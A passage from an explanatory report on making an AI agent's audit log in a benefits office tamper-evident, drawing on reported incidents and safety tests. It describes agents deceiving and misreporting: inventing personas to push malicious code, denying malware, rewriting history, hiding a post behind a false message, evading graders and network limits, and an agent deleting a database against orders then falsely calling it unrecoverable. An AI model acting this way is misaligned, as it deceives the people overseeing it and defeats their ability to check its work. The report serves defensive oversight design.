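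The length of the two reports gives some idea of the effort involved. OpenAI's runs to 37 pages and the outside researchers' to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But OpenAI decided which dates the outside researchers could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong still called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that American transport-accident investigators have.

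METR wants investigators to have more access than it had at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers misbehaving, and that it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved. The audit office could do this for a benefits office, and it should choose the dates. The ministry should keep the old model version so that someone can rerun it on the same letters. Rerunning it can show that the agent tends to make a certain mistake, but not that it made the mistake on 17 November.

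### The benefits office with three different logs

The state of the district office's log determines what the office can establish about its four payments. Suppose the audit office received the last evening head on Tuesday 8 December. The agent had changed the first three bank account numbers before then and changed the fourth on Wednesday morning. The table assumes for now that the ministry kept no copy of the model's messages.

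| Question | Log intact | Log altered since Tuesday evening | Every copy of the log lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where did the four payments go? | Known | Known, from the treasury | Known, from the treasury |
| Under whose user name did the bank account numbers change? | The agent's | The agent's in three cases, uncertain in the fourth | Unknown, unless the case-file history survives |
| Did the supervisor approve the changes? | No | No in three cases; check the signed lists for the fourth | Unknown, unless the signed lists survive |
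| What had the agent read? | Four letters with the same wording | Three of the letters | Unknown |
| Whose files did it open? | Known | Unknown for Wednesday | Unknown |

With an intact log, the investigator can find every action on the four cases in an afternoon. The transcripts contain four letters asking for a change of account in the same wording, which suggests that one person wrote them all, but the log cannot identify that person. The investigator also has to look for other victims. The office changes about five bank accounts a day, so it has made about 85 changes in the 17 working days since 17 November. Checking them all against a letter and a signed list would take about 14 hours if each took ten minutes. Wednesday's records are weaker evidence than the rest because the audit office held no log head covering them before the telephone call, but they agree with the treasury's list.

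In the second condition, the hash chain passes every check, but the log shows the fourth payment going to the household's old account, while the treasury's list shows it going to the account ending 7731. Either somebody changed Wednesday's records and recalculated the chain, or the office's program recorded the wrong account. The investigator cannot determine which from the hashes. The first three cases are as well established as before, because Tuesday's head still matches.

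If the agent started at eight on Wednesday and stopped at three, it took about 4,375 actions. The treasury can confirm about 350 payments, and the telecom company about 350 sent messages. That leaves about 3,675 changes and look-ups without an outside record. If the office backs up its case files every night, the investigator can compare Tuesday's backup with the current files. This shows each field that had a different value at the end of the day, but not changes that someone reversed.

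The ministry's copy of the messages could fill in much of the rest, but not changes that a person made under the agent's name.

If burglars take both computers on Wednesday afternoon but Tuesday night's copy of the log survives in another building, the investigator can check that copy against Tuesday's head and lacks only Wednesday's records. If no copy survives, the register of heads still shows the number of the last record, so the office knows how much it has lost. Nobody can recover the records from a head, but the office could use it to check a copy that turned up later. The treasury and the banks can show that 608 went to the wrong account. Without the ministry's messages or a surviving case-file history, the office cannot prove whether its agent sent it there.

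The office's report should give these limits for each period. For the second condition, it might read: "We know where all of Wednesday's payments went, but not which case files the agent opened that day." If more evidence arrives later, the office should add a dated correction instead of quietly replacing the text. OpenAI (2026) did something similar with its first public notice about Hugging Face, adding updates dated 29 July and 26 August above the original.

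## Judging whether a capable agent could alter or avoid the log

An investigator who finds that Wednesday's log does not match the treasury's list has to consider whether the agent changed the log. That depends partly on whether the agent had the skill and permissions to do so, and partly on how agents tend to behave. Evidence that an agent could rewrite a log does not show that it would try.

### Five ways a log can fail

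A log can mislead an investigator even if nobody has changed its stored records. In the last column below, the witness is the audit office.

| Failure | Example in the benefits office | Does a witnessed hash chain reveal it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records changed afterwards | Someone edits the account number in an old payment record | Yes, if the witness already held a head covering that record |
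| Records removed | Someone deletes the record of an unapproved account change | Yes, on the same condition |
| Actions that nothing records | A rent changes in the database without passing through the office's program | No |
| False content at the moment of recording | The program writes "accepted" for a payment that the treasury refused | No |
| A keeper misled or pressured | The manager deletes a month of records because a message says the disk is failing | Only if the keeper changes or deletes records the witness's head covers |

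A hash chain cannot show that a log is complete, because the chain head depends only on the records that reached the log. If three payments bypass the program, the log and its head are the same as if the agent had never ordered them. A better hash function would not help, since any hash function gives the same output for the same input. Only a source outside the log, such as the treasury's list, can reveal the missing payments. The chain also cannot detect a record that was false when it was logged.

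In the district office, the manager is the log's keeper, meaning the person who controls it. If someone persuades the manager to edit last month's records, the audit office will find the edit at its next comparison. But the chain does not protect against someone persuading the manager to dismiss a failed check as a software fault.

### Advice from six national cyber agencies

Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advised on agents and logs in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026), one of the six, announced it on 1 May.

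In one of their invented scenarios, an employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The employee has no authority to ask for this, but the agent's permissions allow it, so the agent deletes the logs because it was told to, not to hide its own actions. In the benefits office, a clerk who had misdirected a payment could make the same kind of request. The manager should therefore assume that anyone who can instruct the agent can do anything to the log that the agent can, and that this may include someone who writes a letter the agent reads.

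In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by an agent that handles purchasing, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions did take place under the agent's name. A hash chain would confirm that nobody had altered the logs. The agencies also warn that an agent's tools may operate outside what an organisation monitors, which would leave some actions unrecorded.

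They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. They also recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs. The district office's log computer is already stricter about deletion, because it accepts no deletion requests over the network.

The guidance contains no experiments or rates, so it shows what these agencies consider plausible, not how often it happens. Its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is the hardest for the district office to follow, because the office's agent changes bank account numbers and orders 400 payments a day. The office could follow it by letting the agent prepare payments and having a clerk release them. At 20 seconds per payment, the clerk would spend a little over two hours a day on this, and many clerks would soon be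 approving payments without reading them.

Low-risk tasks can also be hard to identify in advance. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not put the customer back.

### What agents are able to do

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of outside users and published a system card, a report on its tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. Before letting most of its staff use the model as an agent, the company held it back for 24 hours while several teams ran about a dozen sets of tests. The teams found that an early version was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing hidden side-tasks without a monitor flagging them. Anthropic judged the model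 somewhat stronger at evading safeguards, but not a dramatically greater risk than Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. The model tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 per cent. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. Still, an agent can sometimes get past restrictions set by a company with its own security team, so a benefits office should not rely heavily on an account setting on an old server.

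Taking away one tool may not be enough either. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a user who asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some code but forgot to give it the tool for deleting files. The model emptied the files instead, though it didn't try to hide this. An office should therefore deny the agent all write access to the log, not just remove a delete command.

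A complete and unaltered transcript can still leave out why an agent acted. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic's examination of the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering how a grader would score its work, although its written reasoning did not mention this. In one case it was considering how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

Tests that AISI ran in July 2026 provide the most striking evidence that an agent can mislead people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave seven models a security challenge on simulated networks, in a total of 122 runs. It allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do.

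In the worst run, an agent using Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, tried to put malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, and invented several people to press one of them into approving the code. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then posted support from a second false account (diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison, 2026). According to AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning, it timed this post to look like independent feedback. It then thanked the second account for its "independent verification". The Record reports that the agent also rewrote its code history to remove evidence and called the malicious content accidental.

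The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm. But AISI also says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. A manager in a benefits office has much less experience with suspicious code or false identities than a software maintainer. If the manager receives a message about the log that appears to come from the audit office, a second message confirming it could come from the same source as the first. The manager should telephone the audit office on a number already written in the register before doing anything to the log.

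AISI could still reconstruct what happened, because the agent edited its public posts and code but did not attack AISI's own systems. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, concludes that organisations should consider whether an agent needs to write to any system that may later serve as evidence. In the benefits office, these systems include the log and the case notes, which an investigator will read. The agent changes 600 case files a day, so the program should save the old text on the log computer whenever the agent changes a note.

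### How often agents hide what they did

Anthropic used software to look for unwanted behaviour by Mythos Preview when its staff used the model. The software found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the model's responses and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, reports that the model broke a rule and then tried to conceal it in below 0.001 per cent of interactions. The last column applies each ceiling to the benefits office's 1.25 million actions a year.

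| Behaviour | Versions of the model | Ceiling | Equivalent in the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get round a restriction | Earlier ones and, less often, the final one | 0.01% of responses | 125 a year |
| Breaking a rule, then trying to conceal it | Earlier ones | 0.001% of interactions | 12 or 13 a year |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Earlier ones | 0.0002% of responses | 2 or 3 a year |

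These equivalents are only a rough guide, because a response or an interaction is not the same as an action, and Anthropic's staff do different work from benefits office staff. The company changed the training after seeing these incidents and found no clear case of dishonesty in the final model, though it writes that such tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent". The rates also leave out anything the monitoring software missed.

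In one of the dishonest cases, Anthropic had told an earlier version of the model to take only actions that changed nothing, but the model needed information it could get only by posting a comment. It tried to post one with a command that also printed a message saying nothing was being posted. When the system blocked the command, the model said the attempt had been an accident. A log that stored only the printed message would have contained a false statement from the moment of recording.

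Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed, or when an outage or bug prevented it from finishing. An agent in a district office that loses power twice a week and relies on an old server will often face those conditions. Such attempts could therefore be more common there than Anthropic found, although nobody appears to have measured this.

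AISI's tests produced much higher figures, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in one of its 35 runs. For Mythos 5, that is about one run in five, though few of the actions involved concealment. It would be wrong to treat this as a rate, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

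The set-up also encouraged misbehaviour. In several runs, a mistake in AISI's instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet. But in some runs the agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI is not sure whether the agent knew that its targets were real people. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI declined interview requests, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on AISI's own account so far. METR was due to review the incident independently.

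Despite these caveats, the tests show that a developer's general findings may reveal little about a particular situation. Anthropic had found Mythos 5 roughly comparable in behaviour to Claude Opus 4.8, another of its models. A reader of those findings would not have expected false identities.

The best-known case from ordinary use is older and less well documented. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

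The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) also reports Lemkin's complaints that the agent had covered up faults with invented data and false reports, and had lied about a software test. Replit's chief executive acknowledged the deletion and called it unacceptable, but most of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts.

Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer about restoring the data, or might not have known the data could be restored. The agent's later confession that it had panicked and ignored instructions is no better as evidence than its earlier statements, because the model may simply have generated a plausible explanation when asked for one.

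For someone who keeps a log, the false statement that the data could not be recovered is more worrying than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. A technician in the district office could make that mistake if, after a disk fault, the agent reported that last week's records were beyond recovery. The technician should check the disk and the outside copy before accepting the agent's report.

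Replit responded by automatically separating developers' test databases from live ones, so that a similar mistake would do less damage. Lemkin said he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something, apparently without effect. The benefits office should likewise protect its log with permissions, because an instruction to leave it alone may not work.

### Two readings of the rates

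A manager could reasonably conclude from this evidence that concealment is rare and that cheap measures will catch most of it. Anthropic says the attempts it detected to get round restrictions were never subtle and often failed. AISI discovered its agent's activity when ordinary security monitoring flagged unusual network traffic, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The researchers who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack found that falsified entries were small and easy to spot. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting the conclusions of the May 2026 meeting in Singapore, say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. In a benefits office, the most likely error is probably a misread letter, which an agent has no reason to hide if it hasn't noticed the mistake.

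These rates may understate the risk because they are averages over all the model's work, most of which gave it nothing to hide. Nobody has good figures for how often agents have something to hide and how often they then hide it, but an example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an agent does something it has reason to conceal once in every 10,000 actions and conceals it one time in ten. Overall, it conceals one action in 100,000. In the benefits office, the agent would do something it had reason to conceal 125 times a year and try to hide it 12 or 13 times. An investigator is called in because something has gone wrong, so one in ten is a better guide to the risk than one in 100,000.

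Tests may also understate the problem if the model suspects that it is being tested. Anthropic found evidence that Mythos Preview had privately considered this possibility in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. The company thinks this rate is low enough for its overall picture of the model to be reasonably sound. But the 24 hours of tests before internal release missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only when staff used the model. When outside evaluators gave the model a conversation that showed it already sabotaging its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. Bengio and colleagues' research priorities include tests that work even when a model can recognise them.

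Low average rates of deception are weak evidence about an agent with a reason to hide something. If an agent has just sent money to the wrong account, the investigator should not accept its explanation just because its developer found deception to be rare. Cheap measures are still worthwhile. An agent without write access to the log can't change it directly, even if it wants to, and withholding that access costs the same whether concealment is common or rare.

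The office can also give the agent fewer reasons to break rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. If the manager tells the agent to process every change of bank account by five o'clock, and the supervisor who must approve each one is ill, the agent cannot meet the deadline without breaking the rules. The instructions should allow the agent to leave a case unfinished and name the person to notify. The six agencies also recommend that, by default, agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

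### Four arrangements compared

The table grades how well four ways of keeping the log handle the five failures. "Good" means the arrangement would probably prevent the failure or expose it at the next check, "partial" means it would do so for some actions, and "poor" means it would rarely do so. Grades marked "inferred" are based on evidence from settings other than the benefits office. The others are based on how hash chains work, or on tests and incidents.

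| Failure | Local file, agent is administrator | Separate account | Separate machine | Separate machine with a witness and independent records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records changed afterwards | Poor | Partial (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Good |
| Records removed | Poor | Partial (inferred) | Good (inferred) | Good |
| Actions that nothing records | Poor | Partial (inferred) | Partial (inferred) | Good for payments; partial for the rest (inferred) |
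| False content at the moment of recording | Poor | Partial (inferred) | Partial (inferred) | Good for payments; partial for the rest (inferred) |
| Keeper misled or pressured | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Poor (inferred) | Partial (inferred) |

The agent can rewrite anything in the local file, including its hashes. The separate account is better if the agent controls neither the log nor the program that writes it. It is rated only "partial" because an agent may find a way to regain administrator access, as the results from Mythos Preview's training suggest.

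The separate machine is rated "good" against changes and removals, assuming it accepts only new records over the network. That assumption seems likely to hold, although OpenAI's agents did gain administrator rights over a system that stored their messages. The separate machine has far fewer functions than that system, so it gives an agent less to exploit. The rating covers only tampering by the agent, and without a witness, a person at the keyboard could still rewrite the whole log.

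For the last three failures, the separate machine scores no better than the separate account, because it stores whatever the program sends it. Buying only a second computer therefore improves protection only against changes and removals. The treasury's list covers unrecorded and falsely recorded payments at almost no cost. For look-ups and changes to case files, the office has only the ministry's copy of the model's messages, which has the gaps described earlier, so those grades stay at "partial".

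No arrangement protects the log well if its keeper is misled. Having the audit office as a witness helps because anyone trying to hide an old change would have to deceive the office as well as the manager. The two should therefore not rely on the same messages or on each other's assurances. If the manager reports that a failed check was only a software fault, the audit office should ask for the log and run the check itself.

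The agencies recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get past its safeguards. Most of these tests need specialists, but the office can do a simple version. On each visit, the technician can log in under the agent's account and try to open, change and delete a test record on the log computer. All three attempts should fail. This takes about ten minutes and would reveal whether an update had restored the agent's old permissions, though it cannot show whether a capable agent could regain them.
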